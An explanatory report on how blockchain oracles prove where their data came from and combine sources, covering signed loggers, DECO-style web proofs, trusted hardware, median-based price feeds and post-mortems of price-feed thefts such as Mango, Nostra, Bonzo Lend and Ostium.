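Three methods of proving where data came from matter for automatic agreements. The simplest is to have the instrument sign its own readings.

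A temperature logger can store a private key, a secret number, in a chip. The logger's maker publishes the matching public key. For each reading, the logger creates a message containing, for instance, its serial number, the shipment number, the time and the temperature, and computes a signature from the message and the private key. Anyone can use the public key to check whether the signature is valid for that message. If the carrier's agent changes 9.1 degrees to 7.1 in the log, the check fails, and nobody can feasibly compute a new signature that passes without the private key.

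A valid signature therefore shows that a holder of the private key signed exactly this message. To conclude that this logger measured this temperature, a buyer also has to trust several people on points the signature check doesn't cover. The maker must have put the key into this logger and kept no copy, and no one may have extracted it since. Whoever set the clock must have set it correctly, and the probe must have been working and connected.

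Signatures also do not expire by themselves. A log from a shipment that stayed cold in March still has a valid signature in May, so the contract must require the log to show the current shipment's number and times within the current trip.

When such a system breaks, people usually worry about a stolen key or a fault in the checking program. Reports are sometimes forged. White, who keeps a public chronicle of crypto failures, records that an attacker forged a price update in December 2026 and took about $2.23 million from the trading and lending system Hydration. But the Paris thermometer case would have required no forgery, because if Météo-France's station had signed every reading, the signature on the reading of 21.9 degrees would have been valid.

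### Proving what a website sent

Many facts an agent might rely on are on web pages, such as a carrier's tracking page or an airline's flight status page, rather than in signed logs. Browsers use a protocol called TLS to check that they are connected to the real site and to encrypt the traffic. It would be convenient if an agent could save that traffic and show it to a contract as proof of what the site sent.

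A visitor's record of a TLS session can't prove to an outsider what the server sent. The server proves its identity once, at the start, with a signature that others can check. After that, the server and the visitor authenticate everything with secret keys that they both hold. The visitor knows that a page came from the server because nobody else has the keys and the visitor didn't write it, but an outsider can't rule out that the visitor did. For example, a carrier's agent could write a tracking page showing a Thursday delivery, authenticate it with the shared keys, and produce a record that looks exactly like a real one.

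*DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2020) describes a way around this that doesn't require websites to change anything. The method adds a verifier, typically an oracle node, to the visitor's side of the connection. The party who wants to prove something is called the prover.

First, the prover and the verifier open the TLS connection together, acting as a single client. Each gets only a share of the key that authenticates messages, while the server holds the complete key as usual and doesn't detect the split. The two then jointly compute the request to the server, using a technique that hides any password in it from the verifier. When the server's encrypted answer arrives, the prover must commit to it by handing over a value that prevents the prover from swapping the answer later. The verifier releases its share of the key only after receiving that value.

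The proof works because the prover commits to an answer before it has the whole key. Without the whole key, it could not have authenticated a page it had forged, so a committed answer that later passes the check must have come from the server.

In the last step, the prover can reveal the page or keep most of it private with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about some data is true without disclosing anything else about the data. A buyer could prove that a bank page shows a balance above 10,000 dollars without revealing the exact balance. One example that Zhang, Maram and colleagues built was a confidential bet on a stock price, settled by a contract.

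They also dealt with the subtler problem that a genuine page can contain words the visitor wrote. A carrier may be able to type "delivered" into a comment box on the tracking site. The prover therefore has to show that the word appears in the right field of the page, not just somewhere on it.

A completed proof establishes that a server with the right certificate sent this content in this session. The verifier can be sure of this because it took part. A smart contract can't take part because it can't keep secrets or make connections, so it has to trust the verifier. If the prover and verifier work together, they hold both shares of the key and can authenticate whatever they like. An oracle node secretly run by the carrier of the chilled goods could therefore vouch for a tracking page that never existed. The parties also depend on the website and on the companies that issue website certificates.

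Later systems of the same family, many of them sold as "zkTLS", mostly change the verifier's role. In one common variant, the verifier no longer shares the key but relays the encrypted traffic and keeps a copy. This is faster, but the verifier must be sure that it is connected to the server and not to an impostor. The most widely used encryption mode on the web also does not by itself guarantee that encrypted traffic can be decrypted in only one way, so the copy proves what the page said only if the protocol adds a further check.

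### The warning about BN254

On 6 December 2026 Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso of the Ethereum Foundation warned that BN254, an elliptic curve used in the cryptography behind very many zero-knowledge proofs, "should now be treated as insecure". Today's computers can exploit the weakness without the need for a quantum computer, according to Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*. The foundation has not explained what the weakness is or how much an attack would cost. Drake wrote separately that people should assume well-resourced adversaries can carry out practical attacks.

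The warning was mainly for users of Tornado Cash, a service that hides who sent money to whom, and two similar services, Railgun and Privacy Pools. CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026) says the warning also covers bridges, which move assets between blockchains, and other applications that depend on BN254 proofs. No report describes an actual attack. Neither White nor CoinLab names an oracle or a web-proof service among the systems affected.

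Some web-proof services are probably exposed anyway. From 2017 until May 2025, BN254 was the only curve for such proofs that Ethereum supported with built-in operations, so it was the cheapest choice for any contract that checks proofs itself. A web-proof service that relies on such a contract probably used it. Someone who could forge a proof could then get the contract to accept that a site had displayed "delivered" when no such page ever existed, without involving the site or the verifier. If the verifier instead checks the proof on its own machine and sends the contract only a signed result, the verifier would accept the forged proof, but its operators could change the software within days. Any escrow job under ERC-8183 whose evaluator is a contract that verifies proofs could be exposed in the same way.

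Flaws are hardest to deal with in contracts that nobody can alter. Tornado Cash is one, so the foundation could not repair it and told users to withdraw their money over the following weeks. Designers often make a contract unalterable so that its users need not trust an administrator, but the contract then keeps its original cryptography for as long as it runs.

Signed sensor readings do not normally use BN254. They rely on ordinary digital signatures, as wallets do, and the foundation considers ordinary wallets safe.

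### Readings relayed by protected hardware

The third method replaces the trusted verifier with a trusted chip. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, which Allen and colleagues call a trusted execution environment. Neither the rest of the machine nor its owner can read or change what happens inside. The chip can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running there. The signature can be traced to a key that the chip's maker vouches for.

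Zhang, Cecchetti and colleagues (2016) built an oracle on this idea in *Town Crier*, four years before *DECO*. A contract on Ethereum takes a request for information such as a flight's status, and a relay passes it to a program in the sealed area of an Intel chip. The program opens its own TLS connection to the airline's website, picks the status out of the page and signs it with a key that exists only inside the sealed area. The contract accepts only answers signed with that key. Before relying on the service, anyone can check the attestation to confirm that the key belongs to the published program and not to a modified one. The program can also read pages behind a password, because users' login details stay hidden from the operator.

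The answer then comes with evidence that a known program fetched it from a known website. As long as the chip works as its maker promises, the operator can't change the answer, but can still switch the machine off or cut its connection. The danger here is a flaw in the hardware, whereas in *DECO* it was collusion between prover and verifier.

Researchers have found such flaws repeatedly. *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) used only software to extract the keys that Intel chips used to sign attestations. Intel issued updates and renewed the keys. In autumn 2025, academic teams published three more attacks, which required physical access to the machine but only inexpensive equipment. *Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues) bypassed the memory protection of current Intel and AMD server chips. *WireTap* (Seto, Duran and colleagues) and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto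 and colleagues) recovered attestation keys, the latter from a newer generation of machines. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist someone with physical access to the hardware.

For an oracle, a leaked attestation key is worse than a leaked secret, because whoever holds the key can run any program and present its output as the sealed program's. If a contract accepts every genuine chip of a certain type, an attacker may need only one compromised machine, anywhere, to submit false data until the chip's maker learns of the compromise and revokes the key.

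How much this matters depends on who has the machine. If it sits in a large cloud company's data centre, an attacker would need an insider or the kind of pressure a state can apply. But many operators of blockchain services run their own machines, and an operator with a stake in the outcome has the physical access these attacks require. If the carrier hosts the oracle, the protection is weakest against the carrier, the party it is meant to restrain. Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock has the same problem. Dependence on such chips is already widespread. By Allen and colleagues' count, infrastructure that uses trusted computing builds nearly half of Ethereum's blocks.

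### A cold logger in a warm container

Suppose the carrier and the buyer use everything described so far. The logger signs each reading, the carrier's website publishes the log, and a sealed program fetches it and passes it to the contract. No key has leaked and no chip is faulty. The highest signed reading is 7.6 degrees, so the contract pays the carrier. But the logger spent the trip next to the cooling unit's outlet, and the pallets by the door reached 15 degrees.

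The origin checks show that the recorded temperature came from this logger and that nobody changed it afterwards. The buyer, however, wanted the goods themselves to stay at or below 8 degrees. If the highest reading was 7.6, somebody still has to establish that the goods were never more than 0.4 degrees warmer than the logger recorded, which depends on where the logger was and how accurately it measures. Many loggers are accurate only to about half a degree, so even an untampered, well-placed one could not quite prove that the goods stayed within the limit.

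Allen and colleagues note that a trustworthy source can often substitute for trustworthy data. This rule is usually reasonable for a national weather service, but less so when one of the parties owns the source or when the parties' money gives someone a new reason to tamper with it. Proof of origin still prevents several kinds of fraud in the chilled-goods deal.

| What went wrong | Does a check of origin catch it? | What else could reveal it |
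|---|---|---|
| Someone edited the log after the trip | Yes, the signature fails | A second copy of the log |
| The carrier sent a log from an earlier trip | Only if the contract checks the shipment number and times | The logger's own sequence of readings |
| The carrier invented a tracking page | Yes, unless the verifier is in on it or the chip is compromised | The site's own records |
| The logger was colder than the goods | No | An inspection on arrival, or a logger placed by the buyer |
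| The logger drifted and read two degrees low | No | A calibration test |
| An employee entered a false arrival time at the warehouse | No | The truck's position records |

The first three faults lie between the source and the contract, where anyone with a computer can check the evidence. Checking the rest requires someone who was near the container, or a second measurement that the same person did not control. In Paris there were neighbouring stations, a humidity reading that changed at the same moment, and many enthusiasts who follow airport temperatures as a hobby. A shipping container has no neighbouring stations and is usually closed, so outsiders have little to check its readings against.

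Before the truck leaves, the parties can make the logger's readings more trustworthy by agreeing where it goes, having someone independent seal it in place among the pallets, and recording its serial number and last calibration in the contract. The freight inspector they chose as evaluator could do all of this and also put a thermometer into a pallet at the warehouse. But the inspector would then be the source as well as the evaluator, and the buyer would be relying on one person's honesty at both ends of the trip.

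## Combining many sources into one value

The usual way to avoid relying on one person's honesty is to ask several people and combine their answers. This works best for prices, because many exchanges publish them at the same time. The largest oracle networks mainly supply prices.

### How a network agrees on a price

Chainlink is the biggest oracle provider. In May 2025, its networks served 68% of the value that depended on any oracle, according to Zhai, Zhang and colleagues in *Validity Is Not Enough* (2026). Its feed for the price of ether in dollars has 31 nodes, which work in rounds. One node acts as leader and requests a price from all of them. Each node fetches a price from its own data source, signs it and sends it to the leader. Once the leader has 21 prices, it waits briefly for late ones, sorts the prices into a list and sends the list back to the nodes with the signatures.

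The nodes check the signatures, then approve the list if an hour has passed since the last update or the price has moved by more than 0.5%. When 11 nodes have signed, the list can go to a contract on the blockchain. According to Chainlink's *Offchain Reporting*, that contract checks that enough nodes signed and then gives the median to any other contract that requests it. The network pays for one transaction per round instead of 31.

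The median is the middle value of a sorted list. Suppose five nodes report prices of 99, 100, 100, 101 and 1,000. The mean is 280, a price that no node reported, and the median is 100. If the last node had reported a million, the mean would have passed 200,000, but the median would still have been 100.

Real feeds do receive extreme outliers. In one round that Zhai and colleagues found, two of the 31 nodes reported an ether price of about 27 billion dollars, while the rest reported prices between 3,862 and 3,892 dollars. The mean would have been more than 1.7 billion dollars.

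### How many false reports a median tolerates

If one of the nodes that saw 100 also reports 1,000, the list becomes 99, 100, 101, 1,000 and 1,000, and the median is 101. A third false report of 1,000 raises the median to 1,000. The median of five reports therefore tolerates two false ones, and in general the median of 2f + 1 reports tolerates f. For the median to exceed every honest report, at least f + 1 reports would have to exceed all the honest ones, but only f are false.

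A network needs more than 2f + 1 nodes to tolerate f faulty ones because some reports never arrive. The leader can't distinguish a failed node from a slow one, so it has to be able to proceed while f nodes are silent. But the silent nodes may be honest, with all f faulty nodes among those that answered. To be sure of 2f + 1 reports, the network therefore needs 3f + 1 nodes. This is why 31 nodes tolerate ten faulty ones, rather than the fifteen they could tolerate if every report arrived.

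*Chainlink Offchain Reporting Protocol 3.0* (Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues, 2025) also tolerates up to f faulty nodes, where f is less than a third of the total. It requires f + 1 signatures on each report so that at least one correct node has approved it. If further nodes merely crash, the feed may stop, but the protocol should not produce conflicting results.

Within these limits, the median always lies between the lowest and highest honest reports. This gives less protection when the honest reports are further apart. Zhai and colleagues collected 84,097 rounds of the ether feed from March 2021 to June 2025 and kept the 72,711 that were complete and free of suspicious values. In the round with the widest spread, reports ranged from 3,077 to 3,510 dollars, a difference of 13.13% of the median. The market was moving fast, and the nodes had checked different sources at slightly different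 times.

They then simulated what ten colluding nodes could have done in each round. In the worst round, the nodes could have caused an expected price shift of up to 3.57% if the leader was honest and 8.47% if the leader was one of the ten, because the leader has some influence over which reports enter the list. Even with a dishonest leader, the expected shift exceeded 1.58% in only about one round in a hundred. The guarantee is therefore fairly tight on an ordinary day but loose in a crash, when lending contracts most need an accurate price.

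A lower share of faulty nodes helps. When Zhai and colleagues assumed at most five faulty nodes out of 31, and no waiting period for the leader to exploit, the largest expected shift fell from 7.85% to 2.34%. To tolerate ten faulty nodes at that ratio, the network would need 61. Other protocols guarantee more than a result within the range of honest values. *Self-Stabilizing Replicated State Machine Coping with Byzantine and Recurring Transient Faults* (2025) describes one by Stolz and Wattenhofer whose result lies at most t places from the honest median in the sorted list of values, where t is the number of faulty nodes it allows for. The difference in dollars can still be large, because the protocol doesn't limit the gaps between neighboring values.

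### Getting by with a simple majority

*DORA* (Chakka, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of nodes needed to tolerate f dishonest ones from 3f + 1 to 2f + 1 by assuming that honest reports are usually close together. The designers fix an "agreement distance" in advance. Several nodes act as collectors, and each looks for f + 1 reports that all lie within that distance of one another. At least one of these reports must be honest, so the others and the mean of the group all lie within the agreement distance of an honest report. Collectors may find different groups, so the blockchain puts their messages in order and the first valid one counts.

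If no group forms in time, a larger set of 3f + 1 nodes takes over and computes an ordinary median. Chakka and colleagues tested how often this would happen using bitcoin prices from seven exchanges over a month in late 2022, which included the collapse of FTX, one of the seven. Bitcoin had averaged about 19,600 dollars shortly before. A group formed in 99% of one-minute rounds with an agreement distance of 53 dollars, and in 93% with a distance of 25 dollars.

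The result can lie outside the range of honest reports by up to the agreement distance, so a larger distance makes the fallback rarer but lets the result fall further outside that range. Honest reports are sometimes much further apart than DORA's normal mode is designed for, as in the ether round with a spread of 13%.

DORA can tolerate dishonesty in almost half of a committee, but the committee is drawn at random from a larger pool in which more than two thirds of the nodes must be honest. With a few hundred nodes in the pool, a committee with a dishonest majority is very unlikely. This assumes that the adversary chooses which nodes to corrupt before the draw. An adversary who can bribe or break into nodes afterwards needs only a majority of the committee. Chakka and colleagues expect operators to redraw the committee regularly.

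### Twenty nodes reading one website

All these thresholds count nodes, so they offer little protection if the nodes fail together. Suppose each of twenty nodes is wrong one day in twenty, independently of the others. Ten or more will be wrong on the same day roughly once in 90 million days. But if all twenty read the same website, they amount to one source, however many operators run them. If that website is wrong one day in twenty, all twenty nodes will be wrong on that day.

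Chakka and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for faulty sources. To tolerate a given number of them, each node must query twice that number plus one and take the median before reporting. With five exchanges, for example, two can be faulty. A source that supplies no price also counts as faulty. In their data, four of the seven exchanges supplied no price in more than half of the 30-second windows.

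According to *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026), nodes can share not only a website but also exchange data, cloud infrastructure and reporting committees, and these shared dependencies can defeat a network that looks decentralised. Breidenbach and colleagues concede that their limit of a third does not cover a software error that brings down every node at once. One party can also pose as many anonymous nodes, as *Two thousand years of the oracle problem* points out. Chainlink avoids this by choosing the nodes for its price feeds itself, so users have to trust its choice.

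Even separate exchanges are not fully independent, because traders buy an asset where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive until the prices meet. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied a Polymarket bet on whether bitcoin would rise over five minutes. The bet settled on a Chainlink price that was combined in three steps. Several data firms each averaged prices across many exchanges, giving more weight to larger trades. Each node then took the median of the firms' prices, and the network published the median of the nodes' results.

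A large enough trade on Binance alone, the largest exchange, could move the combined price across the line that decided the bet, because over five minutes the two prices stayed within a few hundredths of a percent of each other. After the bet launched, the net flow of orders on Binance in the last ten seconds before settlement rose by about 50%, and part of the resulting price movement then reversed. Dai and colleagues conclude that some bettors were trading bitcoin to win their bets. The nodes still reported the market price correctly, even though somebody had moved it.

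### Prices taken from trading pools

Some feeds take prices from trades on the blockchain, so no node has to fetch outside data. These trades happen in a pool, a contract that holds two assets and exchanges one for the other with anyone. In the simplest kind of pool, the contract keeps the product of the two amounts it holds constant, and the price is the ratio of those amounts.

A hypothetical pool holds 1,000 tokens and 1 million dollars, so a token costs 1,000 dollars. The product of the two amounts stays at 1 billion. When people buy tokens, they add dollars and remove tokens, which raises the price. At a price of 2,000 dollars, the pool must hold about 707 tokens and 1,414,000 dollars. A buyer who pushed the price that high paid about 414,000 dollars for 293 tokens. If the price elsewhere is still 1,000 dollars, those tokens are worth only 293,000 dollars, and the buyer has lost about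 121,000.

Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, use this loss to measure how robust a feed is. To shift a pool's price up or down by a factor r, a trader must lose

depth × (√r + 1/√r − 2),

where depth is the amount of money in the pool beforehand, here 1 million dollars. For a doubling, the bracket is 1.414 + 0.707 − 2, or about 0.12.

| Price off by a factor of | Loss as a share of depth | Loss in the invented pool |
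|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.23% | 2,300 dollars |
| 1.5 | 4.1% | 41,000 dollars |
| 2 | 12.1% | 121,000 dollars |
| 4 | 50% | 500,000 dollars |

The formula helps designers judge how much value a feed can safely support. It estimates the cost of corruption, which Müller and colleagues want to be far larger than the gain from corruption for the same error. The invented pool gives a sixfold margin to a lending contract that could lose 20,000 dollars if the price doubled, but a contract that could lose a million should not use this pool. Small errors deserve the most attention because they cost so little to cause. An error of 10% or less may change the outcome of an agreement that pays everything or nothing depending on whether a price is above a threshold, so such an agreement needs a far deeper pool than a loan with a wide safety margin.

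The model makes several assumptions, some of which make the feed look safer than it is. It assumes that the pool starts at the fair price and that trading in the pool does not affect the fair price. It leaves out fees, which would make manipulation more expensive but also discourage the traders who correct a wrong price. The calculation covers a single moment and treats the loss as final, so a feed that reads a pool at one instant, while a trade can still be undone, may have much less protection than the formula suggests. Many newer pools also concentrate their money around the current price, so their depth changes as the price moves and the simple formula does not hold for them.

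With several pools, the designer must decide how much each should count. Suppose one pool has a depth of 8 million dollars and two others have 1 million each. If they count equally, the two shallow pools form a majority, so an attacker can move the median by manipulating only 2 million dollars of depth. If they count in proportion to depth (liquidity weights), the deep pool alone sets the median, and the attacker must manipulate 8 million. Müller and colleagues proved that for medians, no other weights give a higher minimum cost of manipulation, whatever the size of the error.

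For a weighted mean, liquidity weights are again the best choice when errors are small. The mean then costs up to twice as much to distort as a weighted median, because every pool contributes to it. For large errors, the mean can be much cheaper to distort than its total depth suggests, and no set of weights is best for errors of every size. The median is therefore the better choice for a designer worried about a price that is off by a factor of five.

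The choice between a mean and a median doesn't matter if traders immediately remove any price difference between the pools, because both give the same price. The cost then depends only on the pools' total depth. Real markets lie somewhere between this case and fully separate pools. In either case, the amount of money behind a feed matters more than the rule for combining prices.

### Averages over time, limits and halts

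A feed can also combine readings from different moments. If a price is 100 for 29 minutes and 200 for one minute, its average over the half hour is about 103, so a brief distortion has little effect. But if the price really falls from 100 to 80 and stays there, the average is still about 93 ten minutes later, and a lending contract that relies on it overvalues the deposits it holds.

Bai, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Ormer*, describe the same trade-off between short windows, which let distortions through, and long ones, which leave the feed behind the market. They suggest using a median over time, which ignores a brief spike. Calculating the exact median would cost about three times as much in blockchain fees as an average, because the contract has to store old prices. They therefore estimate it from a small, fixed amount of data and combine a shorter window with a longer one. On past prices,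 this reduced the average error by 15.3% and the delay by 49.3% compared with a time average.

Polymarket's five-minute bet was a real test of averaging. In August 2026 the company stopped settling the bet on a single price and began using an average, which from 14 August covered the last 60 seconds. Trading in the last ten seconds then affected only a sixth of the settlement price. Dai and colleagues found that the signs of manipulation largely disappeared. The accounts they suspected had made 7.4 million dollars in the affected rounds in the 79 days before the change, and 8,000 dollars in the 79 days after. The delay did little harm because a bet can settle on a slightly old price, but a lending contract can't wait so easily in a crash.

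Feeds also go stale because updates cost money. Between updates of the ether feed, a contract may read a value up to an hour old and off by up to 0.5%, or by more while a new report is on its way. Xiong, Liu and Li (2026), in *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi*, contrast such feeds with those where users fetch a freshly signed price when they need one. Pyth, a large network of the second kind, can update prices in 300 to 400 milliseconds, but the user pays for each retrieval.

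Under a deviation limit, the oracle ignores any report too far from the others or from the last accepted value. This blocks absurd numbers, but in a real crash it may discard the correct price and keep the old one. *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Concerns in Solana Smart Contracts* (2025) warns of serious market distortions in that case. According to Zhai and colleagues, Chainlink's protocol sets no such limit on individual reports because prices are so volatile, which is how a price of 27 billion dollars could enter a list.

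An automatic halt, or circuit breaker, suspends a contract when a price moves too far too fast. In simulated attacks, Xiong and colleagues reduced the price error from 55.56% to under 5% by combining a time average with a halt that adapts to the market. But during a halt, nobody can sell the deposit behind a failing loan. In the chilled-goods escrow, a halt that outlasted the deadline would have the same effect as an outage, so the buyer could gain by triggering a halt.

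*Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* recommends reporting the uncertainty in a price to the contract instead of sending a single price that hides it. When sources disagree, a lending contract could ask for larger deposits, lend less or liquidate more slowly. An escrow that must pay one side or the other can't make gradual adjustments like these.

### When there is only one thing to observe

Taking a median doesn't help when every node fetches the log of the truck's single temperature logger, but the parties could add more observers. Three loggers, one each from the carrier, the buyer and the inspector, would tolerate one false reading if nobody could tamper with two of them and all three were placed where the temperature was the same. *Swarm Oracle* (2025) extends this idea to a group of robots that each observe a physical fact and report it to a contract. The contract groups matching reports,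 averages out sensor noise and requires a majority. This might suit a building site or a field that many parties care about, but for one 10,000-dollar shipment, a dozen independent robots would probably cost more than the fraud they prevent.

When the question has a yes or no answer, such as whether the truck arrived by Friday, the median of the reports is the majority's answer. A dishonest majority therefore reverses the payment, whereas with a price it might make the result only slightly wrong.

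Disagreement about what a term means is harder to resolve. Suppose the contract says only that the load must stay at or below 8 degrees. Three loggers correctly measure the air at 7.6 degrees, and two inside the pallets correctly measure 8.9. The median is 7.6, so the carrier gets paid, but only because more loggers were in the air than in the pallets. Adding loggers would not settle whether the parties meant the air or pallet temperature, and neither would asking a panel of AI models that all read the same vague sentence.

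## How price feeds have been made to report false values

Most known thefts through price feeds have hit lending contracts, which let an attacker turn a false price into cash quickly. If the feed reports $100 for a token worth $1, the token's owner can deposit it as collateral, borrow far more than it would sell for, and never repay. The people who supplied the contract's money bear the loss.

False prices have reached contracts in several ways. Sometimes a trader moved the market price, and the feed correctly reported the result. Sometimes a contract accepted a report that no authorised reporter had made. Sometimes intruders broke into the systems that produce genuine reports, so the false price arrived with a valid signature. Adding sources helps when a trader has moved the market, but it does little against forged reports or compromised reporters unless the extra source reaches the contract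 by a separate route.

### Moved markets

A small theft in 2020 drew early attention to the danger. On 18 February an attacker took about 640,000 dollars from bZx, a lending and trading protocol on Ethereum. bZx's contracts took prices from exchanges on the blockchain that held little money for trading sUSD, a digital dollar. The attacker's purchases pushed up the price on those exchanges, so the contracts valued sUSD at more than two dollars. The attacker could make these purchases without being rich by using a flash loan, which needs no deposit because the borrower takes it out and repays it within a single transaction.

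bZx had lost about 350,000 dollars three days earlier. Many accounts treat both incidents as oracle attacks, but the main fault in the earlier one was a safety check in bZx's own code, which failed to stop an oversized trade. bZx turned to Chainlink for its prices afterwards.

In the largest case, on 11 October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg withdrew more than 110 million dollars from Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain. He had bought the platform's own token, MNGO, on all three exchanges that supplied Mango's price feed, and Mango's contracts valued the token at up to thirteen times its price half an hour earlier. He described what he had done as "legal open market actions". After a vote by Mango's token holders, he returned about 67 million dollars and kept the rest.

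American authorities arrested Eisenberg in Puerto Rico that December, and in April 2024 a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all three convictions. He ruled that New York was the wrong place to try the two commodities charges, because the case had too little connection there and Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud, finding that prosecutors had not proved that Eisenberg told Mango anything false. The platform lent automatically and had no terms of use forbidding what Eisenberg did.

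That ruling concerns American fraud law and one platform, but it should worry anyone who treats a contract's code as the whole agreement. A party that promised only what the code requires may not break any promise by distorting the price. In the chilled-goods deal, the buyer and the carrier could agree in writing not to interfere with the temperature logger. A court could then at least enforce that promise, provided the parties could find each other and a court to hear the dispute.

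Thinly traded tokens were still causing the same kind of loss in 2026. In February an attacker took about 10.8 million dollars from a market on Blend, the largest lending marketplace on the Stellar blockchain, according to Bankless' *Lending Market 'Blend' Suffers $10M+ Exploit*. The price of a token called USTRY had jumped from 1.05 dollars to over 100. *Blockchain Security Brief*, a newsletter from Rekt, a site that covers crypto thefts, identifies the market as the YieldBlox pool and puts the loss at 10.97 million. The oracle used an average weighted by trading volume, which is meant to limit the effect of small, odd trades. But USTRY hardly traded on the market the oracle used, so one abnormal trade could set the average. The operators of Stellar's network froze some of the stolen money, and the thief ignored a reward offered for returning the rest.

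Moonwell, another lending protocol, lost about 8.7 million dollars later that year after someone drove up the price of an illiquid token, MAMO. White's *Moonwell loses $8.7 million to fourth exploit in less than a year* lists two oracle attacks among the three earlier incidents, one costing 3.7 million dollars in November 2025 and the other 1.78 million in February 2026.

### The price that was 8,306 times too high

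On 17 September 2026 Nostra, a lending protocol on the Starknet network, disclosed that one account had borrowed roughly 3.5 million dollars against Nostra's own token, NSTR, at a manipulated price. Rekt's *Nostra* (2026) cites an independent researcher's calculation that the price was about 8,306 times too high and that the deposit behind the loan was worth about 421 dollars.

The oracle network Pragma supplied the price by combining two quotes, one of them accurate. The other came from the data site GeckoTerminal, which appears to have taken its price from a new trading pool that the attacker had created and that held very little money. If Pragma took a plain average, the false quote must have been about 16,600 times the true price, since averaging it with the accurate quote would roughly halve it. A median would have given the same result, because the median of two numbers is their average.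 With a third quote near the true price, the median would have been near the true price too. Even with only two quotes, Pragma could have withheld a price when they differed so widely.

The accounts differ on who should have prevented this. Nostra attributed the loan to a manipulated oracle price. Pragma says it had warned Nostra beforehand that this feed was high-risk. Nostra had already paused borrowing against two other tokens in March 2025, after its oracle overstated their value about threefold, and it admitted then that it had no fallback source. On 23 September 2026 Nostra's lending market was still closed, including for withdrawals, and Nostra had not published the full account it had promised.

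More price sources would probably have protected Nostra, and they would have helped bZx if they had included deeper markets. Mango already used three sources, but one buyer could move them all. If a token hardly trades anywhere, adding another exchange may barely raise the cost of manipulating its price.

A lender can more simply limit the total it lends against such tokens. By outside estimates, all the NSTR in circulation was worth about 550,000 dollars on the morning of the attack, so Nostra lent more than six times that amount. A limit of, say, 100,000 dollars on all loans against NSTR would have kept the loss to that sum, however false the price.

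### Forged reports

Late on Friday 10 July 2026, American time, an attacker borrowed about 9.05 million dollars from Bonzo Lend, a lending protocol on the Hedera network, against a deposit worth a few dollars. The deposit was in the token SAUCE, which was trading near 0.2 HBAR (Hedera's own currency), or between one and two US cents. Bonzo's contract valued it at about a trillion times as much.

Nobody had traded SAUCE near that price. The false figure came in a price update for Supra, the oracle that Bonzo used, and the update's signature was all zeros. Supra's verifier, the contract that checks signatures, should have rejected the update, but a flaw in the check let it through. The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million* (2026), which draws on Bonzo's preliminary incident report, stresses that the attacker had not stolen a key or broken any cryptography. Supra acknowledged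 the flaw and repaired it. Bonzo says its team could describe the cause only because the repair let it inspect how the contract behaved, which suggests that Bonzo had been relying on a check it could not fully examine.

According to the security firm QuillAudits, Bonzo at first attributed the pause to volatile markets, without mentioning a cause or a loss, and published its report hours later. Bonzo's total for the loss excludes about $1 million that a second account borrowed while the false price was in force. That account later contacted the team and said it would return the money. Including it would bring the total to about $10.06 million.

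The attack on Hydration, the Polkadot-based trading and lending system, looks similar, but its cause is less clear. Hydration detected it on 3 December 2026. Its contracts had valued each SPY token at 2 billion dollars, according to Antipov (2026) in *Нарисовал $2 миллиарда — забрал реальные деньги*. If the token tracks the American stock fund with that ticker, as its name suggests, it should have been worth a few hundred dollars. The attacker got away with about 1,421 ether, worth 2.23 million dollars.

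White, in *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million*, attributes the false price to a forged update from Wormhole, a network that carries signed messages between blockchains. According to EconoTimes' *Hydration Plans to Reopen EVM Deposits and Transfers in Stages* (2026), Hydration blamed Frontier, the software layer that lets it run programs written for Ethereum. Both may be right, because a contract with a sound signature check can still accept a forgery if the underlying software runs the check incorrectly. But no published explanation connects the two accounts, and Antipov calls the technical findings preliminary.

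Hydration upgraded Frontier within a day or so and began to reopen in stages, with lower limits while it watched for more trouble. It offered the attacker a reward of 160 ether for returning most of the money, an offer that expired on 5 December. It also reported that a well-meaning hacker had returned some funds, but didn't say how much. Antipov notes that the final loss is still unconfirmed and that Hydration's lending market for the apyUSD token remained closed because of unpaid debts.

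Using more exchanges or more nodes would not have stopped the false price for SAUCE, because the attacker's update never went through Supra's signers. The weak point was the program that accepts or rejects incoming messages. The same is true of Hydration if its price update was indeed forged.

QuillAudits points out that Bonzo had prices from both Chainlink and Supra for HBAR and for USDC, a digital dollar, but not for SAUCE. It recommends using two feeds for every asset that a lender accepts as a deposit, and comparing them before the contract trusts either. With a separate verifier for each feed, this would probably have stopped the Bonzo loan, since an attacker would have needed a flaw in both verifiers on the same day. It would protect less against a fault like Hydration's, in the software that runs every contract on a network, because both verifiers and the comparison run on that software.

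### Compromised reporters

Ostium is an exchange where people bet on the prices of stocks, currencies, commodities and crypto assets without owning them. When a trader wins, a shared pool pays. On 15 July 2026 an attacker used false bitcoin prices to win $23.75 million from that pool.

According to Rekt's *Ostium*, the contract used a bitcoin price of 5,000 dollars and then one of 60,000. The security company Halborn describes the attacker's gain as the difference between an artificially low price and the market price, so the real price was probably close to the higher figure. The attacker took almost no market risk because they had set the price on which the profit depended.

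Galaxy Research's *Ostium Left an Opening for Exploiters and $24m Went Out the Door* explains that a contract identified who had signed each of Ostium's price reports and looked for that signer on a list. This check worked as its designers intended, but it did not test whether the price was accurate. One authorised signer's report was enough, according to QuillAudits' *Ostium $23.75M Price Report Signer Compromise Exploit (Explained)* (2026).

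On 29 July, Ostium attributed the theft to unauthorised access to its systems outside the blockchain. It said it had no evidence of a flaw in its contracts or of a breach of the shared accounts that control them, according to The Block's *Ostium blames off-chain breach for $24 million exploit* (2026). Outside analysts are more specific. Halborn attributes the theft to a compromised private key, and Galaxy Research concludes that the attacker held credentials both for signing prices and for delivering them. QuillAudits describes a compromised signing system.

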